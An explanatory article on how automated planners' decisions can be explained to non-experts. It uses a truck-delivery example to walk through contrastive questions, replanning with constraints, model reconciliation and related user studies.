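# Explaining an Autonomous Planner's Decisions to Non-Experts as Tasks Get Harder

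## What a planner does and what a non-expert has to understand

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Planning programs schedule observations for the Hubble Space Telescope, direct mobile robots, and have controlled industrial drilling. The people who rely on these plans did not work them out and often could not have. When a plan looks odd to them, they need a reason for it, and researchers in explainable planning try to provide one.

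Research on explaining planners' decisions developed somewhat separately from the rest of explainable AI. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) trace much of modern explainable AI to a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and its early emphasis on systems that make one decision at a time, such as neural-network classifiers. They argue that planning, robotics and machine learning from experience share the problem of explaining a series of connected decisions, but that researchers in each area have mostly worked on it separately. Non-experts are the hardest audience for these explanations. They rely on the system but have no training in planning software or, in the harder cases, in the task itself.

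### The delivery task

*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty people recruited online a small delivery problem. A driver has to take a package of meat to a butcher and a package of cereals to a grocer. Driving takes 10 minutes between depot and grocer, 15 between grocer and butcher, and 20 between depot and butcher, over a bridge. The meat spoils if it spends more than 21 minutes unrefrigerated, and the bridge has a weight limit that only small trucks meet. There are three trucks: T1 is small and unrefrigerated, T2 is small and refrigerated, and T3 is large and unrefrigerated.

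Three trucks and two orders of delivery make six candidates.

| Truck | Grocer first (10 + 15 = 25 min) | Butcher first, over the bridge (20 + 15 = 35 min) |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Meat spoils on the way | Works |
| T2 | Works, and is the quickest | Works |
| T3 | Meat spoils on the way | Truck too heavy for the bridge |

The best plan is to send T2 by way of the grocer. T1 has to go to the butcher first and takes ten minutes longer, and T3 cannot do the job at all. Most people can check this in a minute or two. But the plan lists only the loading, driving and unloading that will happen, so it leaves out the reason for choosing T2, which is that T1 would arrive with spoiled meat if it took the same road.

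### Model, plan, cost and policy

A planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions, called a plan, to reach a goal. It works from a planning model, which describes the starting state, the available actions with their conditions and effects, the goals and the costs. For instance, driving truck T1 over the bridge has conditions (the truck is at the depot, the driver is aboard, the truck is small), an effect (the truck is at the butcher) and a duration of 20 minutes.

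Krarup and colleagues write a planning problem as Π = ⟨I, G, A, M⟩, where I is the initial state, G the goal, A the set of actions, and M a function that gives each plan a cost. A plan is a list of actions, π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. The conditions for a valid plan are easiest to state when actions don't overlap, as in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025). Let s₀ = I, and let sᵢ be the state that results from carrying out aᵢ in sᵢ₋₁. The plan is valid if the conditions of every action aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁ and G holds in the last state, sₙ. An optimal plan, π*, is a valid plan with the lowest cost M(π).

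With driving minutes as the cost, T2's best plan has M(π) = 25 and T1's has M(π) = 35, while T3 has no valid plan. A user who says "That won't work" is disputing a plan's validity, while one who says "There must be a quicker way" is disputing its cost. A single fact can determine whether a valid plan exists. In a related delivery example from Gigante and colleagues, the truck is at the depot, the driver is at a coffee shop, and there is no way to walk between them, so the task has no valid plan. It would be solvable if the driver were at the depot.

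A fixed list of actions is enough if every action has one predictable result. Otherwise the planner needs a policy, which gives an action for every situation that may arise. Formally, a policy is a function π: S → A from states to actions. Suppose T2 is in the workshop and the bridge closes without warning one day in ten. A policy for T1 might be to cross if the bridge is open and to deliver only the cereals if it is shut. That policy achieves the whole goal with probability 0.9.

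For tasks of this kind, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, use the model ⟨S, A, P, C, I, G⟩, where P gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another and C gives the cost of that step. They compare policies first by the probability of reaching the goal, then by the expected total cost. A policy can be very large because it must specify an action for every state that can come up, and twenty yes-or-no facts about the world allow 2²⁰ states, a little over a million.

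### Planners that search, planners that learn, and language models

The most direct way to solve the delivery task is to search an explicit model. Someone writes the model, often in a standard notation called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and a program searches the possible sequences of actions for one that is valid and preferably efficient. This has a large advantage for explanation because, as Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) observe in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, anyone with the model can evaluate a plan's properties without knowing which algorithm found it.

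Other planners learn from experience. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions in the world or in a simulator and adjusts its policy according to the rewards that follow. The policy is often a neural network, which may contain no readable rule that large trucks must keep off the bridge, even though it rarely outputs the action of sending one across. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) argues that the models used by robots that learn this way are too complex for people to really understand how they produce decisions.

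A language model can also write a plan as text from a task description in ordinary sentences. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) distinguishes this role, the planner, from that of a formalizer, which translates the description into a formal planning model for a conventional planner to solve. Only the formalizer produces a formal model that the plan can be checked against, which matters to anyone who has to explain the plan.

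*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a language model as the planner. Its prompts contain a description of the domain, the problem, the actions taken so far and the actions available. The model must return a list of actions with no extra text, so its reply contains no reasons. One prompt also states that the problem may be unsolvable as it stands and includes an instruction to propose a subgoal or infer what is missing. The resulting plan may therefore rest on facts that nobody supplied.

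### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a classification

For a single classification, a list of the inputs that weighed most may be all the user wants. Feature attribution methods produce such lists, and researchers have applied them to the networks that hold learned policies. Baier and colleagues point out that the list may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the system expects to deal with the consequences. When T2 sets off for the grocer, attribution might pick out the truck's position and its refrigeration, but this wouldn't explain to a dispatcher why the cereals go first.

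A step is usually in a plan because a later step depends on it. Loading the meat at the depot puts it in the truck, where it has to be before it can be unloaded at the butcher. Planning researchers call this connection a causal link and have long used such links to justify individual actions. A causal link shows that a step contributes to the goal, but not that it is better than an alternative, since T1's plan has good causal links too. To show that, someone has to work out what the alternative would have led to, for example by planning again with the user's suggestion as a requirement.

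Explaining a sequence of actions raises other problems that explaining a classifier's output does not. Baier and colleagues note that a plan of hundreds or thousands of steps is difficult to communicate, let alone justify. The objective may also need explaining. Between planning and acting, the world can change in ways the model did not include, and the system may then switch to a new plan that needs its own explanation. Someone also has to decide whether to give the explanation before, during or after the action.

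Baier and colleagues separate three things a user may want explained: the decision sequence, or plan, the algorithm and the environment. "Why does the driver go to the grocer first?" is about the plan. "How did the program search through the routes, and did it check them all?" is about the algorithm. "Why can't T3 use the bridge?" is about the environment as the planning model describes it, and that description may be out of date.

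Non-experts rarely need to understand the algorithm. Chakraborti and colleagues consider explanations of the algorithm suitable for algorithm designers, and recommend explanations in terms of the planning model for end users. How much users ask about the environment and how much about the plan can change as they get used to a system. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) recall a project that automated drilling. Early on, users mainly asked about the model as a whole, to make sure it was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked about particular actions and the alternatives to them. An explanation that covers only the plan may therefore not answer a first-time user's questions.

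### Three gaps between planner and user

Suppose the dispatcher objects to T2 and wants to send T1 through the grocer. The dispatcher may not know about the 21-minute limit. In that case the user, here the dispatcher, is missing a fact, so the user's model of the task, Πᴴ, differs from the planner's model, Π. The two models may differ on the state of the world, what an action does, or what counts as a good plan. Giving the user the missing information resolves the difference, but somebody first has to find out what is missing.

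The dispatcher may also have every fact and still not see what follows from them. The inferential gap is the difference between what the planner and the user can work out from the same information. Sreedharan and colleagues define it through a function Comp(M, κ), where M now stands for a model and κ for a claim about it, such as "no plan with T3 reaches the goal". The function gives the time a reasoner needs to establish whether κ is true in M, and it is infinite if the reasoner cannot do so. A gap exists whenever Comp differs between the system and the human, and it calls for explanation when the human needs longer. Nobody can measure the human's function exactly, so researchers use stand-ins such as the running time of an automated reasoner or the length of the task description.

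Giving people the complete model does not close this gap. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a person with access to the exact model may still be unable to judge whether a plan is valid or optimal. Krarup and colleagues found an example in another of their tasks, a small puzzle about a satellite with two cameras. Participants had a full description and no time pressure, and had to explain why using a particular camera for one image made the whole job longer. Nine explanations gave the time to switch a camera on as the cause, and seven gave the time to calibrate it. Both steps can run in parallel with other actions, so neither caused the delay.

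The planner does not always find a better plan than the user would, though. Krarup and colleagues stress in the 2021 paper that planners commonly return a valid plan rather than the best one, and sometimes return none. A user who insists there is a quicker route may be right, and an explanation that assumes the user is wrong would then be justifying a bad plan.

The remaining gap arises when terms in the planning model have no counterpart in the user's own. The 2021 method of Krarup and colleagues requires the user and planner to use the same names for actions, objects and properties, which is easy with trucks and bridges. It is much harder when the planner works with "expected cost", or when a learned policy reacts to a pattern of numbers that matches no everyday word. Somebody then has to translate, and Sreedharan and colleagues warn that it may be quite hard to establish that the parts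 of the translated model correspond to those of the original. Translation errors can therefore go unnoticed.

### What makes a task complex

Task complexity means how hard a task is to reason about, and it has several dimensions. The table extends the delivery task along each dimension and shows which gap grows most. These pairings of dimension and gap follow from the definitions, but they are a rule of thumb because most real changes widen more than one gap.

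| Dimension | The delivery task made harder | Gap that grows most |
|---|---|---|
| Length of plan | Ten stops in place of two | Reasoning capacity |
| Interacting goals and constraints | A second perishable load and a limit on the driver's shift | Reasoning capacity |
| Uncertainty | The bridge closes on some days | Vocabulary, then facts |
| Number of agents | Several drivers, each with their own news of the roads | Facts |
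| Time pressure | The driver is waiting with the engine running | Reasoning capacity |

The number of candidate plans grows quickly as stops are added. Two stops can be ordered in two ways, but ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a choice of three trucks raises the total to nearly eleven million. Interacting constraints add more difficulty than their number suggests, because each may be harmless until another is present. T3 could still deliver by the bridge if only the spoilage limit applied, or go round by the grocer if only the weight limit did, but the two limits together leave it no usable route.

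*A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) describes three increasingly expressive kinds of planning: classical planning, which uses conditions that are true or false, numeric planning, which adds quantities such as fuel, and temporal planning, in which actions have durations. The delivery task is temporal, since Krarup and colleagues also allow a minute for loading and a minute for the driver to board. Suppose T1 goes straight to the butcher and the spoilage clock starts when loading begins. If the driver boards after loading, the meat arrives at minute 22, which is too late. If loading and boarding overlap, it arrives at minute 21, just in time. A user who adds up the duration of every step will therefore reject a plan that works.

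When outcomes are uncertain, the user has to understand a policy whose quality is described by a probability and an average, and many people find it hard to put either into words. With more agents, the main difficulty is that the facts are scattered. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of search and rescue, where those inside the scene and those outside it have different views of the same situation. Time pressure adds nothing to the task itself, but it matters because Comp is measured in time. A dispatcher who needs four minutes to check a plan can't finish if the truck leaves in two.

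### Faithful, understandable, trusted, relied upon

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the plan. For example, "T2 can go by the grocer because its refrigeration keeps the meat fresh past 21 minutes" is faithful. An explanation is understandable if the user can draw correct conclusions from it. A dispatcher has understood the sentence about T2 if they can predict from it that T1 would have to visit the butcher first.

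An explanation can have either property without the other. A printout of every route that the planner examined is faithful, but on a ten-stop day it is useless. "Meat always travels in the refrigerated truck" is simple and leads to the right choice today, but it did not determine the plan. The rule fails on any day when meat is the only delivery, because T1 can then cross the bridge in 20 minutes and do the job just as well. Complex plans are hard to explain largely because shortening a faithful account means leaving out some of what determined the plan.

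Trust is an attitude, the degree to which the user expects the system to do well. A dispatcher who rates the planner six out of seven is reporting trust. Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. A dispatcher with calibrated trust trusts the planner on ordinary weekday routes but doubts it on market days, when its travel times are wrong. Reliance is what the user does, such as accepting or rejecting a plan. A dispatcher who seriously doubts a plan but sends T2 out anyway, because there is no time to check, shows high reliance and low trust. A questionnaire alone would record the doubt but miss the reliance.

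## Answering "why this plan and not another?"

A dispatcher who asks "Why T2?" usually has another truck in mind. That alternative is called the foil, and an answer to "why this rather than that?" is a contrastive explanation. The same question can need different answers depending on the foil. Krarup and colleagues (2021) give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other things, but the person asking might have wanted to know why he robbed at all.

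### What people ask about a plan

Krarup and colleagues showed three animated plans to fifteen people from outside planning research to find out what they would ask. In one, a family crossed a river by boat. In another, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third, a robot arranged objects on a grid. Participants replayed each animation until they ran out of questions. Of the 168 questions they wrote, 157 were "why" questions and 11 were "what" or "how" questions. For the delivery and grid animations, the instructions were to ask about decisions in the plan, which encourages "why" questions. The river crossing is the fairer test because participants could ask anything about it, and 65 of their 67 questions were "why" questions.

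These tasks were simple, however, and the participants knew the rules. Krarup and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people assessed an agent playing the video game StarCraft. Over 70% of their questions were "what" questions, mostly about parts of the game that were hidden from them. Users who can't see the state of the task probably need that information before a contrastive answer helps them much.

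Krarup and colleagues split each "why" question into a fact and a foil, and arrived at seven types of contrastive question.

| Question | Delivery example | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than left out? | Why does the driver board T2? | 75 |
| Why A at this point, rather than action B? | Why drive to the grocer now, rather than over the bridge? | 35 |
| Why is A missing, rather than included? | Why does nobody load T1? | 17 |
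| Why does A come before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | Why deliver the cereals before the meat? | 10 |
| Why does A happen outside a time window, rather than only within it? | Why unload during the butcher's lunch break, rather than only in opening hours? | 6 |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | Why load the meat now, rather than ten minutes later? | 6 |
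| Why does A not happen within a time window, whether or not it also happens at other times? | Why not refuel between ten and eleven as well? | 2 |

The remaining 17 questions were either not contrastive or not about the planner. One participant asked why a square in the animation had changed colour.

In the 35 questions that contrasted one action with another, the participant named or clearly implied the action they expected, as in "Fisherman should pick up Daughter". In most of the other questions, the foil was the opposite of what happened, but the participant may have had a more specific alternative in mind without stating it. For example, someone who asks "Why does the driver board T2?" might think the driver should board T1 or should still be loading.

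Krarup and colleagues deal with this through an interface where the user picks one of the seven question types and fills in the action, truck or place from menus. This makes the foil explicit, but the user has to know the names used in the planning model and work out which question type matches their doubt. A non-expert may need help with both.

### Answering by planning again

Once the foil is explicit, the obvious way to find out what is wrong with it is to try it. Krarup and colleagues do this in a loop:

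1. The user asks a question, and the software turns its foil into a constraint, φ.
2. The software adds the constraint to the planning model Π. Every plan for the restricted model, Π × φ, is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ.
3. The original planner solves the restricted model and returns a hypothetical plan.
4. A separate program checks the hypothetical plan against the original model.
5. The interface shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and differences.
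6. The user accepts a plan or asks another question, about the original or about any of the hypothetical plans.

When a user keeps adding to the same line of questions, the result is (Π × φ₁) × φ₂, and so on. The questioning ends when the user is satisfied or gives up, but the software can't detect which of the two happened.

The software adds the constraints to the model as ordinary facts, conditions and goals, so any planner that can process the model can be used to answer the questions. To forbid an action, the software adds the fact "this action has not happened", which is true at the start. The action makes the fact false, and the goal requires it to be true at the end, so no plan containing the action can succeed. To require an action, the software adds a new fact that the action makes true and includes that fact in the goal. It represents a time window as a condition that holds only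 between two moments.

To swap one action for another at a given point, the software keeps the plan up to that point, carries out the user's action, and plans again from the resulting state. The result may be less efficient than a plan built around the user's idea from the start, because the early steps were preparation for something else.

### Comparing the trucks

The times in the delivery task depend on a few assumptions. Loading takes one minute per package, boarding takes one minute, unloading takes two minutes per package, and none of these steps overlap. The driver loads the cereals first. The 21-minute limit runs from when the meat is in the truck until the truck reaches the butcher.

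| Step | T2 by way of the grocer | T1 over the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Load cereals, then meat | Minutes 0–2 | Minutes 0–2 |
| Board | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| First drive | 3–13, to the grocer | 3–23, to the butcher |
| First unloading | 13–15, cereals | 23–25, meat |
| Second drive | 15–30, to the butcher | 25–40, to the grocer |
| Second unloading | 30–32, meat | 40–42, cereals |

The meat is in T1 at minute 2 and arrives at minute 23, exactly on the limit. The meat would spoil if the driver loaded it before the cereals. If the time limit ran from the start of loading, loading and boarding would have to overlap, but the two trucks would still be ten minutes apart.

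Suppose the dispatcher asks, "Why does the driver board T2?" The software forbids boarding T2, and the planner returns the T1 plan, which takes 42 minutes instead of 32. According to *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019), the comparison should list the actions that stayed the same, those removed, those added, and the difference in cost. Here all seven original actions are removed, because each one involves T2, and seven actions with T1 replace them. The list is faithful, but the dispatcher has to read it closely to see that only the truck and the order of the stops have changed.

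The natural follow-up is "Why can't T1 go by the grocer as well?" The software keeps the ban on T2 and also forbids T1 from crossing the bridge. This time there is no plan. If T1 stopped at the grocer, the meat would reach the butcher 28 minutes after loading, seven minutes too late.

Asking for T3 alone produces no plan either, because the weight and spoilage limits together rule out both roads. The interface reports only that it obtained no plan, so the dispatcher would not learn why.

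### What the comparison leaves out

The side-by-side display shows that T1 takes ten minutes longer and goes a different way, but it doesn't explain that T1 has to go that way because the meat would otherwise spoil. Users noticed similar gaps when Krarup and colleagues tested their software with twenty volunteers on a small warehouse problem. One participant wanted to see "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", and another asked for an answer written as a sentence.

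Ten of the volunteers saw the differences in colour, with the costs marked, and ten saw only the two plans. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without it. Both groups could ask questions and see hypothetical plans, so the experiment is evidence for highlighting the differences, not for replanning itself. Most of the volunteers were engineers, software developers, researchers or students, who may find a table of actions easier to read than a dispatcher would.

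Krarup, Coles and colleagues later automated the search for the missing cause. In *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, they remove details such as a spoilage limit from the model until the two plans cost the same. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* continues that work.

The planner may also satisfy a constraint in a way that misses the user's point. In the warehouse, a user might ask why the robot Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. The planner returned a plan in which Tom sets up the shelf, never uses it, and then carries on as before, taking 23 minutes rather than 20. When Krarup and colleagues also required the shelf to contribute to a goal, the planner had Tom put a pallet on it and pick the pallet up again, which took 29 minutes. Neither plan fairly tests the user's idea. Similarly, if a dispatcher asks for the driver to board T1 and the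 model lets drivers get out again, the quickest plan is to board T1, climb out and take T2. The dispatcher might then conclude that using T1 adds only a minute or two.

The hypothetical plan is also only one of many that satisfy the constraint, and it can differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. When goals conflict, a user needs to know what every possible plan would have to give up, and one example can't show that.

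Sometimes the user's suggestion leads to a better plan. Krarup and colleagues found this surprisingly often when they asked the planner randomly generated questions about its plans for difficult problems. One substitution led to a crate-stacking plan a third shorter than the original. The planner had not found the best plan the first time, and the substitution happened to steer it away from an unpromising part of the search. The right response is to tell the user that their plan is better and explain where the saving comes from.

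### A trial with home-energy schedules

The largest of these trials with non-specialists concerns household electricity. Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024), in *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, built a system called Cuttlefish that plans a week of hourly battery charging and appliance use for a home with changing electricity prices. They recruited participants online and kept data from 128. All participants judged schedules for two invented characters, Alice, who works days, and Bob, who works nights and has tighter requirements. About half could also ask questions by adding a requirement, such as running the dishwasher in a particular period. Cuttlefish then showed them the new schedule beside the old one and how many pence it added to the bill.

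| Average rating out of 7 | With questions | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, Alice | 5.72 | 5.34 | 0.033 |
| Satisfaction, Bob | 5.63 | 5.02 | 0.010 |
| Ease of understanding, Alice | 5.58 | 5.22 | 0.055 |
| Ease of understanding, Bob | 5.33 | 5.08 | 0.169 |
| Usefulness, Alice | 5.94 | 5.57 | 0.029 |
| Usefulness, Bob | 5.58 | 5.20 | 0.076 |

People who could ask questions were significantly more satisfied with both schedules. They also said the schedules were easier to understand, but those differences could easily be chance, and nobody tested whether they understood more. People who could ask questions spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 for the other group, partly because they had to ask at least five questions about each schedule and wait for the answers. Some of their extra satisfaction may have come from the extra time and involvement.

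Contrastive answers had a larger advantage in satisfaction for Bob's more constrained week than for Alice's, but a smaller advantage in understanding. If that pattern is real, they could make people happier with plans for complex tasks without helping them understand those plans. The evidence is thin, though, because everyone saw Bob's schedule second and Liu and colleagues did not test the difference between the characters.

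The trial also showed that users could not always express the question they meant. Some participants wanted to ask why the washing machine ran at one time rather than another. The form could only add requirements to those already in force, so the new schedule often contained an extra wash that nobody wanted.

### The price of each answer

In Cuttlefish, questions took an average of 117.5 seconds to compute. Waiting was the most common complaint, and some questions timed out without an answer. Slowness is a basic weakness of the method because every answer requires a complete new planning run.

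Krarup and colleagues measured how much time a constraint adds to that run. They generated 840 random questions about twelve benchmark problems in scheduling astronauts, stacking crates and operating lifts. The median increase in planning time was under four seconds for every problem, and on some the constraint made the planner faster. A question is therefore about as hard to answer as the original task was to plan. That is fine when planning takes a second, but the planner needed 245 seconds for the hardest crate-stacking problem, and 29 of the 70 questions about that problem were still unanswered after six minutes.

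Those medians cover only the questions for which the planner found a plan. It failed on 86 of the 840, about one in ten. It failed most often on questions that removed an action (30 of 120), which were also the kind people had asked most. Many of these failures came from short plans, in which nearly every action may have been necessary. The true answer would then be that no plan works without the action, but the user learns only that the planner didn't find one.

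Asking several questions in a row rarely made a problem too hard to solve. Krarup and colleagues added up to twelve constraints, one at a time, to each of thirty problems. With all twelve, the planner could still solve twenty of the problems within five minutes. Only three had become too hard by the fifth constraint, and the warehouse volunteers asked about four or five questions each on average. Difficulty tended to jump with a single constraint rather than build up gradually, so neither the user nor the software can easily predict which question will make the problem too hard.

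### Tasks with continuous quantities

The delivery model treats spoilage as a time limit. In a more realistic model, the meat would warm at a rate that depends on the weather, and the truck would speed up and slow down. Systems that combine separate choices with continuously changing quantities, such as cars, generators and planetary landers, are called hybrid systems. Sarwar's thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), applies the replanning method to hybrid systems and builds on work that Sarwar and colleagues began publishing in 2020.

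The thesis covers eight kinds of question. Several match those in the 2021 taxonomy, such as replacing an action, forbidding it, or making it happen before or after a certain time. The new ones are whether an action could happen fewer times and whether the whole plan could take less time or fewer steps. For some questions, one new plan is not enough for a fair comparison, so Sarwar's software repeatedly tightens or loosens the constraint by halves and replans until the hypothetical plan is good enough to rival the original. This adds more planning runs.

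A failed search is also harder to interpret in a hybrid system. No program can decide for every hybrid problem whether a plan exists, so when the planner returns nothing, the task may be impossible or the search may not have gone far enough. Sarwar adds a separate check that tries to prove that no behaviour of the system within a set limit reaches the goal. If the proof succeeds, the user can be told "there is no plan within this limit" instead of "the planner found nothing". Leaving out "within this limit" would make the explanation unfaithful, because a plan may still exist beyond it.

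### Using the foil to select reasons

Some agents can answer contrastive questions without planning again. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) works with agents built from beliefs about the world, desires (the goals they pursue) and intentions (their chosen courses of action). A programmer writes the agent's options in advance as a tree. At some points the agent has to carry out every branch, and at others it picks one. The reasons for an action are the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that made it possible, and the preferences or obstacles that ruled out other branches.

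In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can use a staff card in the kitchen, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or buy the best coffee at a shop. Ann is out, both cards are available and the agent has money. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" contains six reasons, but only two remain if the user adds "instead of your colleague's".

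| Reason | Kept? |
|---|---|
| The agent wanted coffee from the kitchen | No, either card would do for that |
| A staff card was available | No, this is true either way |
| Ann was not in her office | No, this ruled out her coffee, not a card |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No, this has no bearing on which card |
| It had its own card | Yes |
| It prefers using its own card to using a colleague's | Yes |

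The algorithm uses the foil to decide what to leave out of the explanation. It finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate, and drops the goals and conditions that lie above both. It keeps the conditions for the chosen action and the obstacles and preferences that mattered from that point onwards. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that a user who found one of those odd would have asked about it instead. That assumption is reasonable for a four-step plan, but in a plan of several hundred steps, a user may well question a late action because they misunderstood an early one.

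To measure how much this shortens answers, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, and compared full and contrastive explanations for every action and every possible foil. Once full explanations exceeded about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew. This is encouraging for complex tasks, where explanations are often too long for readers to follow. But Winikoff counted reasons in artificial trees, and a shorter answer is an improvement only if it includes the reason the user needs.

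### When the user doesn't state the foil

If the user asks only "Why did you fetch your own card?", without naming an alternative, Winikoff's algorithm considers every action the agent could have started with instead. It drops a reason only if that reason is irrelevant to all of them. This is cautious, but it can leave the explanation no shorter. The agent could also have set off for the shop, and all six reasons are relevant to that alternative, so by these rules the user gets the full explanation.

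The other approach is to guess one foil, which keeps the answer short but can leave out information the person needs. Suppose the dispatcher asks "Why T2?" with T1 in mind, and the software assumes T3. It correctly answers that T3 is too heavy for the bridge and would spoil the meat on the other road. But it doesn't mention that T1 could do the job in ten more minutes, which the dispatcher might have accepted.

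Something similar probably happened in Winikoff's experiment with people. In one scenario, a robot making pancakes flipped one with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation used tossing it as the foil. The pancake had to be ready either way, so the filter removed that reason. Participants preferred the full explanation, perhaps because they had been wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at all. Winikoff recommends having users name the foil themselves, which works if they know enough about the task to think of one.

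## Correcting what the user wrongly believes about the task

A dispatcher who doesn't know the bridge has a weight limit may well ask why T3 can't take the direct road to the butcher. Planning again would show only that the planner found no plan, but telling the dispatcher about the limit would answer the question.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that a plan can be the best one in the planner's model and still look foolish to a user whose model is different. Its method, model reconciliation, compares the two models and looks for the smallest set of facts that would make the plan look best to the user too.

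### What counts as an explanation

Let Π be the planner's model and Πᴴ the system's estimate of the user's model. C(π, Π) is the cost of plan π in model Π, and is infinite if the plan doesn't work in that model. C*(Π) is the lowest cost of any plan in Π. The plan to be explained, π*, is optimal in the planner's model, so C(π*, Π) = C*(Π). If C(π*, Πᴴ) is greater than C*(Πᴴ), the user can think of a plan that seems better.

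An explanation is a set of corrections, E, that turns the user's model into Π̂ᴴ = Πᴴ + E, where

C(π*, Π̂ᴴ) = C*(Π̂ᴴ).

Every correction must make the user's model match the planner's on some point. This stops the system from inventing a falsehood to persuade the user, but the explanation can still be false if the planner's model is wrong.

When the user names a foil, π̂, the plan only has to work in the corrected model and cost less than that foil there: C(π*, Π̂ᴴ) < C(π̂, Π̂ᴴ).

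### Which fact the dispatcher needs

Suppose T2 is in the workshop, so the best plan is to send T1 over the bridge. The dispatcher doesn't know about the weight limit or the 21-minute spoilage rule.

| Facts the dispatcher knows | Plans that look best | Does T1 over the bridge look best? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | T1 or T3 by the grocer, 25 minutes | No |
| Weight limit | T1 or T3 by the grocer, 25 minutes | No |
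| Spoilage rule | T1 or T3 over the bridge, 35 minutes | Yes, tied with T3 |
| Both | T1 over the bridge, 35 minutes | Yes |

The weight limit alone is enough to answer "Why can't T3 take the direct road?" The spoilage rule would not explain this, because T3 would still look as good as T1. But a dispatcher who knows only the weight limit will probably suggest sending T3 by the grocer, which seems ten minutes quicker than the planner's choice. The dispatcher needs the spoilage rule to see why that fails and why T1 has to take the longer road.

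If the question is "Why send T1 over the bridge?", the spoilage rule is enough and the weight limit is unnecessary.

### Searching for the smallest correction

The software breaks each model into single statements: what is true at the start, what the goals are, and what each action requires, changes and costs. Starting from the user's model, it tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on, prioritizing corrections to actions in the planner's plan or in the plan the user expected. After each attempt it solves the planning problem again to check whether π* is now optimal, and it stops at the first success. The number of possible combinations doubles with each difference between the models, from four with two differences, as in the table, to 1,024 with ten.

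An explanation that is sufficient when the user receives it can become insufficient when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. One tucking action does both. A user who knows neither requirement will wonder why the robot tucks its arm. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain this. But if the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, and doesn't know that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step.

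A lasting explanation gives two other facts: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. The plan then still looks best even if the user finds out about the arm. To find one, the software starts from the planner's model and searches for the largest set of facts where withholding any combination of them would not make the plan look worse than an alternative. The remaining facts form the explanation.

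*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) compared these explanations with two simpler ones on four block-stacking problems. In each problem, the user's model differed from the planner's in ten ways.

| Explanation | Shows that the plan is best? | Survives later facts? | Facts told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every difference | Yes | Yes | 10 |
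| Every difference about actions in the plan | Not always | No | 4–8 |
| Shortest sufficient explanation | Yes | No | 2–3 |
| Shortest lasting explanation | Yes | Yes | 3–5 |

Finding the shortest sufficient explanation took between 12 and 127 seconds, and finding the lasting one took between 5 and 18 minutes. The time rises steeply with the number of misunderstandings the user has. On one problem from another set, it rose from 18 seconds with three misunderstandings to almost two hours with ten. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that a yes-or-no version of the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which puts it in a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

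A quicker version replaces the full check for optimality with simpler tests, such as whether the plan works and whether every action contributes something. It can leave out necessary facts, as it did on two package-delivery problems, where it gave three facts when the user needed five. For hybrid systems, the full check is impossible in general, and Sarwar questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan.

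### The search-and-rescue experiment

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the method in a simulated search of a damaged building. The robot inside has an up-to-date map, but its commander outside has one from before the disaster, so a route through a collapsed wall can look impossible to the commander.

In the first part, 22 students played the robot and explained twelve plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve students could mark as much as they liked and mostly marked every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as possible and mostly gave the shortest sufficient explanation. Since the instructions told everyone to mark the map, this is weak evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting facts. Many participants also added written notes, some of which compared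 the plan's cost with the alternatives' costs.

In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged, for each of twelve maps, whether the robot's plan was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked received one of three kinds, chosen at random: every difference, the differences about the plan itself, or the shortest sufficient set. Most then judged the plan correctly. On some maps, the second kind could show only that the plan worked, not that it was the best, and participants generally recognised this.

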